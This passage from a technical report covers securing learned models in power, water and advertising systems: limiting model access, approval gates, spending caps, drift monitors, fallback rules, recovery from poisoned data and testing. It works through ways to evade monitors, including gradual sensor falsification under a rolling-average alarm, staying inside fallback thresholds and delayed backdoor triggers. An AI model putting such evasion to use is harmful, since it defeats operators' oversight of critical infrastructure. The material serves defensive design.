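Work on private measurement has continued elsewhere. W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026), a September draft from the web's main standards body with editors from Google, Meta and Mozilla, works like this:

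1. When someone sees an advert, the browser stores a note of it on the device.
2. When the person later buys something, the advertiser's site asks the browser for a report. The browser checks its notes and returns an encrypted one.
3. The site always receives a report, even if the person never saw the advert, and can't read it.
4. The site sends many reports to an aggregation service, which adds them up, adds noise and returns only the totals.

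Each browser also keeps a privacy budget that limits how much it contributes to any site's totals. Adding noise once to a total causes much less error than adding it to every record. With an $\varepsilon$ of 2, a total of 1,000 conversions needs noise with a standard deviation of about 0.7 conversions, while randomised response on 100,000 clicks adds an error of about 135. If the advertiser divides that $\varepsilon$ among ten totals, the noise in each rises to about 7, which is still small. However, everyone has to trust the aggregation service to add the noise and keep the individual reports secret.

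The proposal may fare better than the Privacy Sandbox because, as Digiday points out, several browser makers are developing it together. Teams working on Chromium, Mozilla and WebKit have all written early versions of private attribution code, according to W3C's *WG New Spec*. But the proposal is still a draft, it measures only what happens within one browser, and it doesn't replace the data that platforms use to choose adverts.

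Private reports also make fraud harder to find. HUMAN Security discovered SlopAds through unusual patterns in detailed traffic data, and an advertiser that receives only noisy totals couldn't do the same. The W3C draft lists malicious recording of advert views as a possible source of error and leaves sites to manage it. A platform will therefore probably need to keep some detailed records for fraud checks, store them separately, and delete them after a fixed period.

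### Choosing a protection

| Method | Who still holds individual records | What can still leak | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation | The original collector, in less detail | Whatever remains | Less precise targeting or forecasting |
| Federated learning | Each device or company | Records, through the updates | Communication; harder checks for poisoning |
| Clean room | Both companies and perhaps the operator | Facts about one person, through repeated queries | Setting up and policing queries |
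| Private measurement | The person's browser | Little, if the aggregation service is honest | Noise, especially for small advertisers |
| Noisy gradient training | The company that trains the model | Little about one record; the original data if stolen | Less accurate predictions |

Data minimisation should normally come first, because it is the only method here that reduces the risk on all four routes. It also has little effect on accuracy when a model doesn't need the detail, as with the neighbourhood demand forecast. An operator can test this by removing an input and measuring how much accuracy the model loses.

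Differential privacy suits households and shoppers better than industrial plants. It hides individual records while preserving the overall pattern, but a water company or factory often needs to keep that pattern secret. For example, a model trained with noisy gradients may conceal a single pressure reading but still reveal when the pumps start every morning. These operators therefore have to restrict access to the model, protect it as carefully as their engineering files, and delete old versions along with the readings used to train them.

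## Limiting the damage when a model fails

Some attacks will get past the defences described so far, and models also fail without any attacker. An operator therefore has to decide in advance how much harm a wrong model can do and what will replace it. The design work goes in this order:

1. Restrict what the model can reach and change.
2. Define safe limits, and have something other than the model enforce them.
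3. Monitor the model's inputs and outputs.
4. Set the condition for fallback, the simpler automatic or manual procedure that takes over when the model can't be trusted.
5. Rehearse the takeover.
6. Investigate the failure, then restore the model and its data.

The first two steps deserve the most effort because they limit the damage even if nobody notices the failure.

### What the model can reach

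The simplest way to build the outbound-only data transfer that CISA prefers is to have a program inside the OT network send selected readings to an outside server at fixed intervals, while the firewall refuses any connection that starts outside. But the server's replies still enter the network over the program's connection, so a flaw in the program could let an intruder in.

A brokered design puts a server between the two networks. The OT side leaves files there and the AI system collects them, so the two networks never connect directly. The strictest option is a data diode, a link with only a transmitter at the OT end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back, not even a confirmation that the data arrived.

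One-way data transfer suits a model that forecasts or advises, but a model that controls equipment needs a return path, which should carry as little as possible. For a model that controls voltage, the path could carry just a short list of named settings with a number for each. A local controller checks the numbers before acting on them, and the path accepts no files, software updates or remote logins.

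Each AI system needs its own account. If a forecasting model shares a login with an engineer, the model has all of the engineer's permissions, and the operator can't block the model without blocking the engineer too. With a separate account, the operator can give the model write access to only one table and revoke it in seconds. For each action, the log should record the model's version, inputs and output, and the name of anyone who approved the action.

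In a crisis, the operator may have to cut connections altogether. Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), guidance written jointly with agencies in other countries, gives a plan for a fictional electricity transmission company:

1. Stop remote workers from reaching the OT network.
2. Stop remote access from the company's own premises.
3. Cut every connection between OT and other networks.
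4. Cut the less important connections to other OT networks.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

The company decides in advance what triggers each step. A cloud-hosted model stops working by the third step, so the operator could lose it during an attack. The fallback therefore has to run inside the OT network, on data that will still be available there.

### When a person has to approve

An approval gate holds a model's proposal until a named person accepts it. CISA advises operators to limit how much AI controls equipment without human involvement, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. If a model only gives advice, operators can send its recommendations through their existing procedure for approving engineering changes.

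Human approval is too slow for an auction that closes in 100 milliseconds or for frequency control that acts every four seconds. A controller that acts every five minutes leaves enough time to review each proposal, but it makes 288 a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 9.6 hours a day. If one proposal in a thousand is dangerous, the reviewers will see one about every three and a half days, and by then they will probably be accepting proposals out of habit.

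From 2016, staff at Google's data centres carried out an AI system's cooling recommendations by hand. They said this took too much work and supervision, so Google let the system act directly (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

People's time is better spent approving the limits and the exceptions. If software accepts routine changes within an agreed range and refers 1% of proposals to a person, that person has about three a day to consider. The reviewer needs evidence that doesn't come from the model. If nobody answers in time, the equipment should keep its last safe setting or switch to the fallback, and never apply the unapproved change.

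The operator can use the log to detect reviewers who approve proposals without checking them, such as someone who approves every proposal within three seconds. Training exercises that include a few bad proposals measure more directly how well reviewers check.

### A spending cap

The safety filters described earlier check one action at a time. An operator also needs limits on totals, because a thousand acceptable actions can add up to a large loss.

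Suppose an advertiser gives its bidding software $10,000 a day. A fault that makes every bid far too high could spend all of it within minutes. If separate software caps spending at 8% of the daily budget per hour, the most the bidder can spend is $800 an hour, and a three-hour failure costs at most

$$3\times 0.08\times \$10{,}000=\$2{,}400$$

Spent evenly, the budget would come to about $417 an hour, so the cap leaves room for busy periods. But an advertiser that normally spends 15% of its budget between 8 and 9 p.m. would need a higher cap for that hour.

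The $2,400 limit holds only if the cap applies to every 60-minute period. If the allowance resets on the hour, a failure from 1:30 to 4:30 spans four clock hours and could cost $3,200. The software also has to count bids that may still win toward the cap. Otherwise, if charges take ten minutes to appear, it can exceed the cap before it records any of the spending.

The maximum loss is the hourly cap multiplied by the time it takes someone to stop the bidder. At $800 an hour, the whole $10,000 budget is gone after 12.5 hours, so an hourly cap achieves little if nobody checks until the next morning. The system should therefore alert someone when spending reaches the cap two hours in a row. The advertiser also needs an alarm for unusually low spending, because a cap doesn't help when bids are so low that no adverts appear.

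### Monitoring drift

A model drifts when its input data stop resembling its training data. Drift often happens without an attack, for example when a factory changes its production process or a new housing estate changes the demand for water. Monitoring software compares recent inputs, outputs and errors with those from a reference period. If errors grow while the inputs look normal, either the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed or someone is falsifying the inputs within their normal range.

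The reference is often a rolling average, so that ordinary ageing and seasonal change don't set off alarms. A patient attacker can move this average. Suppose a pressure sensor's weekly average is normally 50 psi, and the monitor raises an alarm if it differs by more than 2 psi from the average of the previous four weeks. An attacker then adds another 0.8 psi to the readings each week, while the true pressure stays the same:

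| Week of the attack | Reported average | Difference from previous four weeks | Difference from original reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52.4 psi | 1.8 psi | 2.4 psi |
| 8 | 56.4 psi | 2.0 psi | 6.4 psi |
| 25 | 70.0 psi | 2.0 psi | 20.0 psi |

The rolling comparison never raises an alarm, because the reference follows the false readings at a constant distance. A fixed reference with the same threshold would raise one in week 3, but it would also raise false alarms as the plant aged.

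The operator can use both the rolling reference for sudden changes and a fixed one with a wider threshold, say 6 psi, for slow ones. The fixed reference would catch this attack in week 8. A person should change the fixed reference only on evidence from outside the data feed, such as a reading from a portable gauge.

CISA notes that operators can shift their software thresholds from fixed setpoints towards anomaly detection as their processes mature. Keeping the fixed setpoints as well would be safer, because an attacker can't change them by feeding in false data.

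### Choosing when to switch to the fallback

CISA recommends setting thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, but the operator has to choose them. Suppose a utility uses a learned model to forecast demand every five minutes, or 105,120 times a year, and its fallback forecast is the demand at the same time a week earlier. Suppose also that the two forecasts differ by more than 10% in 2% of cases when the model is working, and in 80% of cases when it has failed.

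The utility switches to the baseline after $k$ large disagreements in a row. If normal disagreements were independent of one another, the number of false switches a year would be about

$$105{,}120\times 0.98\times 0.02^{k}$$

and the average number of forecasts before the utility replaced a failed model would be

$$\frac{0.8^{-k}-1}{1-0.8}$$

Real disagreements cluster, because a heat wave that separates the two forecasts at noon will still be there at 12:05. The third column of the table keeps the overall rate at 2% but gives each disagreement a 50% chance that another will follow it:

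| Disagreements in a row | False switches a year, independent | False switches a year, clustered | Average delay after a real failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,060 | 1,051 | 6 minutes |
| 2 | 41 | 526 | 14 minutes |
| 3 | 0.8 | 263 | 24 minutes |
| 8 | Almost none | 8 | 2 hours |
| 11 | Almost none | 1 | 4.4 hours |

A utility that assumed independence would choose three in a row and expect less than one false switch a year, but it would get one on most working days. The utility should test the rule on its own past forecasts before relying on it.

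A rule that doesn't require disagreements to be consecutive works faster. Switching after eight disagreements in the last twelve forecasts replaces a failed model in about 50 minutes, but it causes about ten false switches a year in the clustered case.

The best rule depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a false switch costs $1,200 in poorer forecasts before staff restore the model, and a failed model costs $5,000 an hour. The eight-in-twelve rule then costs about $11,000 more a year in false switches than waiting for eleven in a row, but saves about $18,000 per failure. It is the better choice if the model fails more often than about once every 20 months.

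An attacker who keeps the learned model's forecast within 10% of the baseline will never trigger a switch to the baseline, so the utility needs enough reserves to cover an error of that size. A single very large disagreement, say 40%, should trigger a switch immediately. An attacker might also try to force a switch because the baseline is easy to predict, which is another reason to check that the grid can run safely on the baseline for days. Returning to the learned model should require a person's decision and a longer period of agreement, or the system may switch back and forth.

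### A cooling system with several layers of limits

The Google cooling system is one of the few documented cases in which a learned model directly controls large equipment. According to Gamble and Gao, a program in the cloud reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, and neural networks predict how possible actions will affect energy use and temperature. The program discards low-confidence actions and chooses from the rest the one that uses the least energy within the safety constraints.

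The program checks its choice against a list of constraints written by the data centre's operators. The local control system then checks the choice against its own constraints before acting. If the AI breaks a constraint anyway, the system automatically moves to a neutral state gradually. Operators can also switch from AI control to conventional rules at any time.

Google also restricted the AI to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings. Even so, the reduction in energy used per unit of cooling grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. The comparison is with the system's own past performance, so some of the gain may have come from other changes.

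For security, the local check is probably the most valuable layer, because an intruder who took over the cloud program would still have to get past it. It offers less protection against a false temperature reading if it relies on the same sensors. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the system failed over, which would be more informative about the safeguards than the energy savings are.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of 9% and 13% over the existing controllers in live tests at two sites. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the learned system only adjusts the targets of a trusted controller, which takes over again when no safe action remains. The system also learned to correct for some badly calibrated sensors, which is useful for accidental faults but might also make it harder to notice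 if someone falsifies readings gradually.

The savings from learned cooling controllers in data centres are better documented than the safeguards. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14% to 21% from a learned controller in a working data centre. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes this use of reinforcement learning as still at an early stage in production-scale data centres. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a September review, reports that evidence from deployments lags behind the algorithms, and that performance has degraded in the field when conditions changed.

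### Running the plant by hand

If the automatic fallback also fails, people have to run the process themselves. In November 2026, the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* called for U.S. policy on AI security to make resilience a central aim, and cited a finding that only 15% of respondents could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*).

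The figure comes from a survey of 696 practitioners that the SANS Institute, a security training company, published a week earlier. According to *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026), SANS asked whether critical processes could continue safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without the central control system. While 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said they were partially capable and 40% did not know. The 40% may be the more useful finding, since those respondents could find out by rehearsing manual operation.

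Hinton (2026) points out in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that respondents judged their own organisations and that seven security vendors sponsored the survey. An earlier SANS survey from 2023 found that 56% of organisations had a plan for reduced or manual operation during an incident and had practised it. The two results don't show a decline, because having such a plan is much easier than running for two days without central control.

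The 15% figure also applies to a much worse situation than the loss of one AI model. A utility whose forecasting model fails still has its control room, and a simple automatic baseline will usually be enough. But CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

Governments now ask for far longer than 48 hours. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) sets a target of maintaining critical services for three months in isolation, and CISA advises preparing for "weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive. The survey doesn't directly measure readiness for isolation, because an isolated plant may still have its local control system. But isolation does make some work manual, and some old equipment can't be isolated without causing operational problems.

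Senior executives were more confident in a separate, smaller SANS survey. All who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised their office IT, and 62% expected to operate temporarily on manual controls. Yet only 58% said their incident exercises had to include the plant managers and frontline operators who would do this work.

The operator can start rehearsing by switching off the forecaster for one quiet shift and running on the baseline, then repeat the exercise at night and without warning. In later exercises, the operator removes the cloud connection, and finally the central controls for one process at a time, with engineers ready to restore them. The operator should record how long each takeover took and which instruments people needed but couldn't read. The Australian guidance recommends keeping a paper copy of the plan and periodically isolating all vital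 systems together, because testing them separately can miss dependencies.

Testing plans regularly seems to help organisations recover faster, though the evidence is weak. Among organisations that tested their plans every year and fully included control systems in their continuity planning, 46% expected to restore their most important facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These figures are expectations rather than actual recovery times, and well-run organisations may simply be more likely to test their plans.

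### Removing bad data and restoring the model

When an operator suspects an attack, it should switch to the fallback and stop all automatic retraining, so that the model can't learn from more false data. It should then save the logs, the current model and the recent data before changing anything else. Restoring an old version first could destroy the evidence of how the attacker got in, and if that route is still open, the attacker can corrupt the restored model the same way.

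The next task is to find the earliest date on which the data could have been false. Suppose a utility retrains its forecaster every Monday and discovers on April 20 that an intruder gained access to its meter data on March 10. The about six versions trained after March 10 are all suspect, so if the utility keeps only the last four, it has no clean version to restore.

Operators need to keep old model versions for longer than an intrusion can go unnoticed. In the SANS survey *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), about one in six industrial incidents took more than a month to detect, and a few took over a year. These figures cover ordinary intrusions at fewer than a hundred organisations, and poisoned data may well be harder to notice. Keeping one version a month for two years would cost little. Old versions can leak operational data, so they should be kept in encrypted offline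 storage with a fixed deletion date.

Deleting false records from a database doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them. The operator has to retrain the model on clean data, starting either from a version that predates the attack or from scratch. If each weekly version starts from the previous one's weights, the contamination can persist after the false records are gone. The false data may have shaped the drift references, the alarm thresholds and the fallback baseline, so the operator has to rebuild those too.

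Operators often cannot tell which records are false. The utility could discard everything from the affected meters since March 10, but it would also lose six weeks of genuine readings. It can instead keep the readings that agree with an independent source, such as flows measured at the other end of a line. An advertising platform that kept a record of its training events can remove all traffic from a fraudulent app and keep the rest.

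An old model may be clean but out of date. If a large factory opened in late March, the version from early March was trained without data on it and may do worse than the baseline. The utility should compare the two on recent trustworthy data and stay on the baseline if the baseline performs better. After the usual pre-deployment tests, the restored model can run alongside the fallback without controlling anything, then regain its permissions one at a time.

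The same survey found that 66% of respondents had backup or failover procedures for OT, but only 33% tested or simulated a recovery. A useful test for a model is to restore a version from six months ago on a spare machine and check that it still runs, because the old version may need a software library, data format or sensor that no longer exists.

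## Testing the system and meeting legal requirements

Operators test a learning-based back end in stages, each closer to real operation, and move on only when the system passes. No single test can show that the system is safe, because the tests that are safe to run leave out many of the problems that occur in service.

### From a simulator to a working network

CISA advises operators to start on equipment built for testing, where rough simulations allow quick repetition, and then to use more realistic systems that still control nothing real. A learned controller would go through four stages:

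| Stage | What happens | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The model runs against a software copy of the grid or plant | Faults in real devices; effects the simulator leaves out |
| Hardware in the loop | Real controllers exchange signals with a simulated process | Equipment outside the laboratory; pressure on staff |
| Observation without control | The model reads live data, and engineers record its proposals without acting on them | What its own actions would have caused |
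| Limited operation | The model controls a small area within narrow limits | Rare conditions; attacks on the full system |

Engineers can use simulation to safely test dangerous cases, such as a false reading during a blackout. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a computer calculates the voltages on a simulated street and sends them to a real transformer controller as if they came from sensors. The controller sends its commands back to the computer, which calculates the next voltages. This exposes late messages and mismatched units, which a pure simulation usually leaves out.

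Testing a system by observing its outputs without giving it control works better for demand forecasts than for controllers, because demand hardly depends on whether anyone used the forecast. Suppose a new voltage controller would raise a transformer's tap at noon, but the old one, which is still operating the transformer, leaves the tap unchanged. The 1 p.m. readings then result from the old controller's setting, so the test can't show how the new one would have handled the voltage after raising the tap.

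*Lifecycle-Integrated Security for AI-Cloud Convergence in Cyber-Physical Infrastructure* (Rashid, Gurung and colleagues, 2026) proposes a limited trial of each model update on 5 to 10% of live telemetry. The system automatically returns to the previous version if the new one predicts a grid frequency outside 59 to 61 hertz or schedules a plant above its rated capacity. These limits catch little besides absurd outputs. ERCOT's relays start disconnecting large customers at 59.7 hertz, so a false prediction of 59.5 hertz would indicate an emergency and still pass. An attacker who has planted a backdoor can also wait to trigger it until the update covers the whole grid.

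The same proposal applies a stricter rule before the trial. An update that is more accurate than the current version but less robust to attack fails automatically. The rule is worth copying because developers watch accuracy every day and may not notice a drop in robustness.

### From old logs to live auctions

An advertising platform can begin by replaying old auctions with the new model. This is cheap and harms nobody, but the log contains clicks only for the adverts that the old model chose. The platform can partly correct for this if it chose some adverts at random and recorded the probabilities. It then estimates the clicks per view under the new model as

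$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf 1[\text{new model also chooses } a_i]\;r_i}{p_i}$$

where $a_i$ is the advert that appeared in view $i$, $p_i$ the probability of choosing it, and $r_i$ is 1 if a click followed. If the platform showed an advert in a random 10% of 100,000 views and got 200 clicks, each click counts as ten. The estimate for showing it every time is 2,000 clicks, or 2%.

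The correction assumes that people would behave the same way under the new model, but attackers will adapt. Suppose a fraudster has 1,000 phones that each click 50 times a day, and the platform considers a limit of 10 clicks a day per phone. In a replay of yesterday's log, only 10,000 of the 50,000 fake clicks get through, so the rule seems to stop 80% of them. After launch, the fraudster spreads the same clicks over 5,000 phones and all 50,000 get through. The rule still helps, because the fraudster now needs five times as many phones, but the log contained no sign of this response. A replay with a new reserve price has the same problem, since advertisers may change their bids.

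In the next stage, shadow scoring, the new model scores live requests while the old one still makes the decisions. The platform's operator learns whether the new model responds in time, how it handles missing data, and where its results differ from the old one's. Attackers and advertisers see no change, so they still have nothing to respond to.

A small live experiment is the first stage in which they can respond. It has three weaknesses:

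- Small differences need a lot of data. To detect a fall in wrongly charged clicks from 1.0% to 0.9% with the usual standards (a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of success), the platform needs about 150,000 clicks in each group. Fake clicks arrive in bursts from the same operation, so the true number is higher.
- The groups may share a budget. If the new bidding rule spends an advertiser's money faster, less remains for the auctions under the old rule, and the new rule looks better than it is. Assigning whole advertisers to one group or the other avoids most of this.
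- A fraudster has little reason to adapt to a rule that affects 1% of traffic. The platform has to keep measuring after the full launch, when adapting starts to pay.

### Choosing measures that reflect harm

A model's error or reward can be a poor guide to damage. In the voltage-control tests, for example, the attack that reduced the reward most was not the one that caused the most violations. A test report should therefore include measures such as these:

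- Unserved load: the energy that customers needed and did not get, in megawatt-hours.
- Unsafe states: the minutes that the equipment spent outside a physical limit, and how far outside it went.
- Wrongful charges: the money billed for invalid views and clicks, before and after credits.
- Lost revenue: what the platform lost, and what honest publishers lost when a filter blocked their traffic.
- Time to containment: how long the harm continued.

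Average error rates are not enough to evaluate these systems. A false-charge rate of 0.1% may be tolerable across a platform but ruinous for a small shop that receives most of the false charges.

Thapa and colleagues argue that research usually measures how accurate or fast a detector is, while an infrastructure operator needs to know how long it takes to contain a problem after it starts. That time includes checking the alarm, deciding what it means, getting approval, acting, and confirming that the action worked.

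Suppose a false reading leaves 20 megawatts of demand unserved. Detecting the problem takes 4 minutes, checking the alarm 10, reaching a manager 15, getting approval 5, switching to the fallback 2, and confirming the result 4. Over these 40 minutes, customers go without about 13.3 megawatt-hours. A detector that needed only 1 minute would reduce the shortfall by 1 megawatt-hour, while letting the shift operator start the fallback without calling a manager would reduce it by more than 6.

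### Attacks adapted to the defence

In a fair test of a defence, the attackers can adapt to it. The operator tells the testers how the defence works, including its thresholds, and gives them the access that a real attacker could get. The testers then attack the whole system, with its detector, limits and fallback in place, and try to cause as much harm as possible. After the developers fix the weaknesses found, the testers start again, because the fixes may have opened another route of attack.

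A weak attack can make a poor defence look good, so testers should first show that their attack works on the undefended system. They should also raise the limit on how much the attack can change the inputs until it succeeds. If it still fails with no limit, the attack is probably broken.

Test results for a fraud filter should include the attacker's costs. In the phone example, the filter stopped 80% of the fake clicks in yesterday's log, but that figure no longer held a day later. A finding that a fraudster now needs 5,000 phones instead of 1,000 remains true for longer, and the platform can compare the price of the phones with the money the clicks would bring in.

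Testers should also try attacks in combination. Rashid and colleagues describe a scenario in which a false frequency reading distorts a demand forecast, a flood of computationally heavy queries slows the AI by 340 milliseconds, and an AI agent then bids $9,000 per megawatt-hour when the market price is $42. The first two attacks make the third more likely to succeed. The researchers conclude that their proposed defences would stop all three, but they worked this out on paper and did not run it on a grid, so the scenario is more useful as a test plan than as evidence that the defences work.

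### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose a model passes 300 independent tests, drawn at random from the conditions it will meet. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

so the tests support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the model fails less than about 1% of the time. For other numbers of tests, the limit is roughly $3/n$.

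A 1% failure rate would mean almost three failures a day for a dispatch forecast that runs 105,120 times a year. To show with 95% confidence that the forecast fails less than once a year, the operator would need about 315,000 tests without a failure, equivalent to three years of operation.

The tests also have to be independent. Three hundred consecutive five-minute forecasts cover only 25 hours, perhaps all in the same mild weather, so they are much weaker evidence than 300 forecasts from different days and seasons.

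None of this limits what an attacker can do. Suppose a controller fails only when three sensors show a particular combination, which happens by chance once in ten million readings. Random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who discovers it and controls the three sensors can make the controller fail every time. The German wind forecast, for example, withstood random noise but not deliberately chosen changes of the same size.

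When all adapted attacks fail, the results support a narrower statement than a percentage, such as "three testers who knew the design, with 50,000 queries and two weeks, found no way to leave more than 1 megawatt-hour unserved". A mathematical proof can cover every permitted input, as the formula for linear forecasters does, but only within the stated bound.

### Faults in the public datasets

Operators of industrial systems rarely share their own data, and much of the evidence for industrial attack detectors comes from a few public datasets. *SoK: Evaluations in Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (Lamberts, Wolsing and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 609 papers published up to 2021 and found that each used 1.3 datasets on average.

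The best known of these datasets comes from SWaT, a small research water-treatment plant in Singapore. The dataset covers seven days of normal operation followed by four days with 36 attacks. According to *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021), one attack lasted 598 minutes and the others each lasted under 30. If the others averaged 550 seconds, the figure the paper uses, the long attack accounts for about 65% of the attack time. A detector that caught only the long attack would therefore catch about 65% of the attack time but only 3% of the attacks.

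The labels are also imprecise. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) explains that they mark when the researchers launched an attack rather than when the plant began to behave differently. A detector that responds to the plant's behaviour can therefore be scored as wrong when it is correct. Some sensor readings also changed without any attack. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) leaves out SWaT's chemical analysers because their baselines shifted by up to 18 standard deviations between records. A detector that picked up only this drift could appear to have detected the attacks.

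A common scoring practice called point adjustment can greatly inflate a detector's results. It counts an alarm in any one second of an attack as detecting every second of that attack. Suppose that attacks take up 12% of the time and last 550 seconds each, and that a program raises an alarm at random in 1% of all seconds. The program will hit more than 99% of the attacks at least once, and its F1 score will be about 0.96 with point adjustment, compared with 0.02 without it.

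*Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) compares several detectors, without point adjustment, against a one-line rule that checks only whether any sensor's average is unusually far from normal. On SWaT, the rule's F1 was 0.972, higher than the 0.946 to 0.950 of three published deep-learning detectors and the 0.966 of the paper's own detector. On data from a water-distribution testbed, the rule's F1 was zero and the paper's detector scored 0.692. Simple rules are therefore not always enough, but a high score on SWaT is little help in judging whether a plant needs a more complex detector. All these scores use the threshold that worked best on the test data, which operators of a working plant cannot know in advance.

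A more basic problem with public click-fraud data is that nobody knows for certain which publishers are fraudulent. SMU's *Buzzcity Mobile Advertisement Dataset*, from a mobile advertising network, labels publishers "OK", "Observation" or "Fraud". According to its description, the "OK" group includes fraudulent publishers that the company failed to detect. A new detector that catches one of them is marked as raising a false alarm, and would score better if it repeated the company's mistake.

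The larger TalkingData set labels clicks by whether they led to an app download, not by whether they were fraudulent. *Predicting fraud of AD click using Traditional and Spark ML* (Gupta, Le and colleagues, 2019) is one of the studies that have used it to study fraud. According to NSU's *TalkingData Kaggle Project*, a university presentation, about 0.25% of the dataset's 185 million clicks led to a download, and TalkingData considered 90% of the clicks it handled potentially fraudulent. If that share applied to the dataset, about 18 million genuine clicks would have the same no-download label as the fake ones.

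Researchers can instead inspect suspicious apps by hand. *Dissecting Click Fraud Autonomy in the Wild* (2021) reports that a tool flagged 584 of 100,000 apps, and that all 60 flagged apps the researchers checked were fraudulent. By the same calculation as before, up to about 5% of the flagged apps could still be legitimate. The check doesn't measure how many fraudulent apps the tool missed among the other 99,416.

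A buyer should ask how a detector performs on data from the buyer's own plant or campaigns, compared with a simple range alarm or rule. The results should be counted per attack as well as per second or click. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that detectors' rankings can change when researchers use a different metric, tuning or way of splitting the data.

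### Why laboratory results may not carry over

Better datasets would solve only part of the problem. The CSIRO review, source of the five-part risk framework described earlier, finds that AI-security research and infrastructure operators work under different assumptions. Researchers typically assume repeatable offline experiments, a clearly bounded system and an attacker with fixed abilities. Operators have to deal with equipment that must keep running, short maintenance windows, old devices, incomplete measurements and vendors who don't let them inspect the model.

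A utility may be unable to use defences that work well in research papers if they need the model's internal weights, thousands of labelled attacks or frequent retraining. For example, if the utility receives a sealed product, only the vendor can do adversarial training.

Thapa and colleagues also find that principles often come without procedures. A policy may require "human oversight" without saying who may switch the model off overnight, what evidence that person needs, or who calls the vendor. They propose judging a defence by five criteria: time from detection to containment, explanations that help staff decide, robustness to combined attacks, control of suppliers, and incident response.

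These findings are consistent with the experiments in earlier sections, but they don't measure how often good defences fail in practice. Many of those experiments used a simulator and an attacker who knew the model completely. An operator can use such experiments to choose which attacks to try, but it has to measure the results on its own system.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Several laws apply to these systems, though few of them were written with AI in mind:

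| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires here |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and users of AI safety components in critical infrastructure, from December 2, 2027 | Risk management, logs, human oversight, resistance to attack |
| NIS2, an EU directive applied through national laws | Mostly medium and large organisations in energy, water, transport and other listed sectors | Security measures, supplier checks, incident reports |
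| NERC CIP, the North American grid security standards | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid and large power plants in the United States and much of Canada | Access control, logging, change control, supplier checks |
| EU data protection and ePrivacy law | Companies that handle the data of people in the EU | A legal basis for using the data, consent for most tracking, security |
| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms with users in the EU | No adverts targeted by profiling children or using sensitive data; risk assessments and audits for the largest platforms |
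| U.S. Federal Trade Commission Act and state privacy laws | Most companies that deal with U.S. consumers | No unfair or deceptive practices; in some states, a right to refuse targeted advertising |

The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment moved the date for this category to December 2, 2027 (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). The EU published the amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, on July 24 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)). The date moved partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. A provider that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply once the EU has officially listed it.

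The duties cover safety components used in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's introduction describes these components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure doesn't need to function. It gives water pressure monitoring as an example and excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. A model that detects dangerous water pressure would therefore probably count, and one used only to detect cyber intrusions would not. A demand forecasting model probably wouldn't count either, but its classification is less clear if its forecasts feed directly into dispatch. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on classification, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, and a provider should check for a final version before relying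 on its own reading.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, against several attacks covered in this report, including data poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. Most advertising systems are not high-risk under the Act. Tools that target job adverts are an exception, because the Act lists them among high-risk recruitment systems.

NIS2 already applies, although some countries were late in passing their national laws. It covers AI models as part of the systems that organisations have to secure, without singling them out. After a significant incident, the directive requires a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within about a month. A utility that needs two days to decide whether a forecast was wrong or falsified will miss the first deadline unless it reports the incident while still only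 suspecting falsification. NIS2 also covers search engines and social networks, including some of the largest advertising platforms.

The NERC standards don't single out AI either. They apply to equipment whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. A forecast that feeds dispatch every five minutes may be covered, while a prediction that a generator will fail next month probably isn't. The change-control standard requires some changes to be tested before they go live, but mainly to confirm that security controls still work, so a model could pass and still forecast badly. Rashid and colleagues note that the standards assume a fixed boundary around protected equipment, which is a poor fit for a cloud service that creates and moves machines automatically. The standards don't cover water companies or most local distribution networks. A separate 2018 law requires U.S. water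 systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and prepare emergency plans.

In advertising, the most actively enforced rules concern personal data and deception. The FTC's order against Mobilewalla and the European Commission's preliminary finding against Meta, both described earlier, relied on general consumer and platform law rather than laws about AI. Refunds for fake clicks depend mainly on the contract between the advertiser and the platform.

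### Guidance that nobody has to follow

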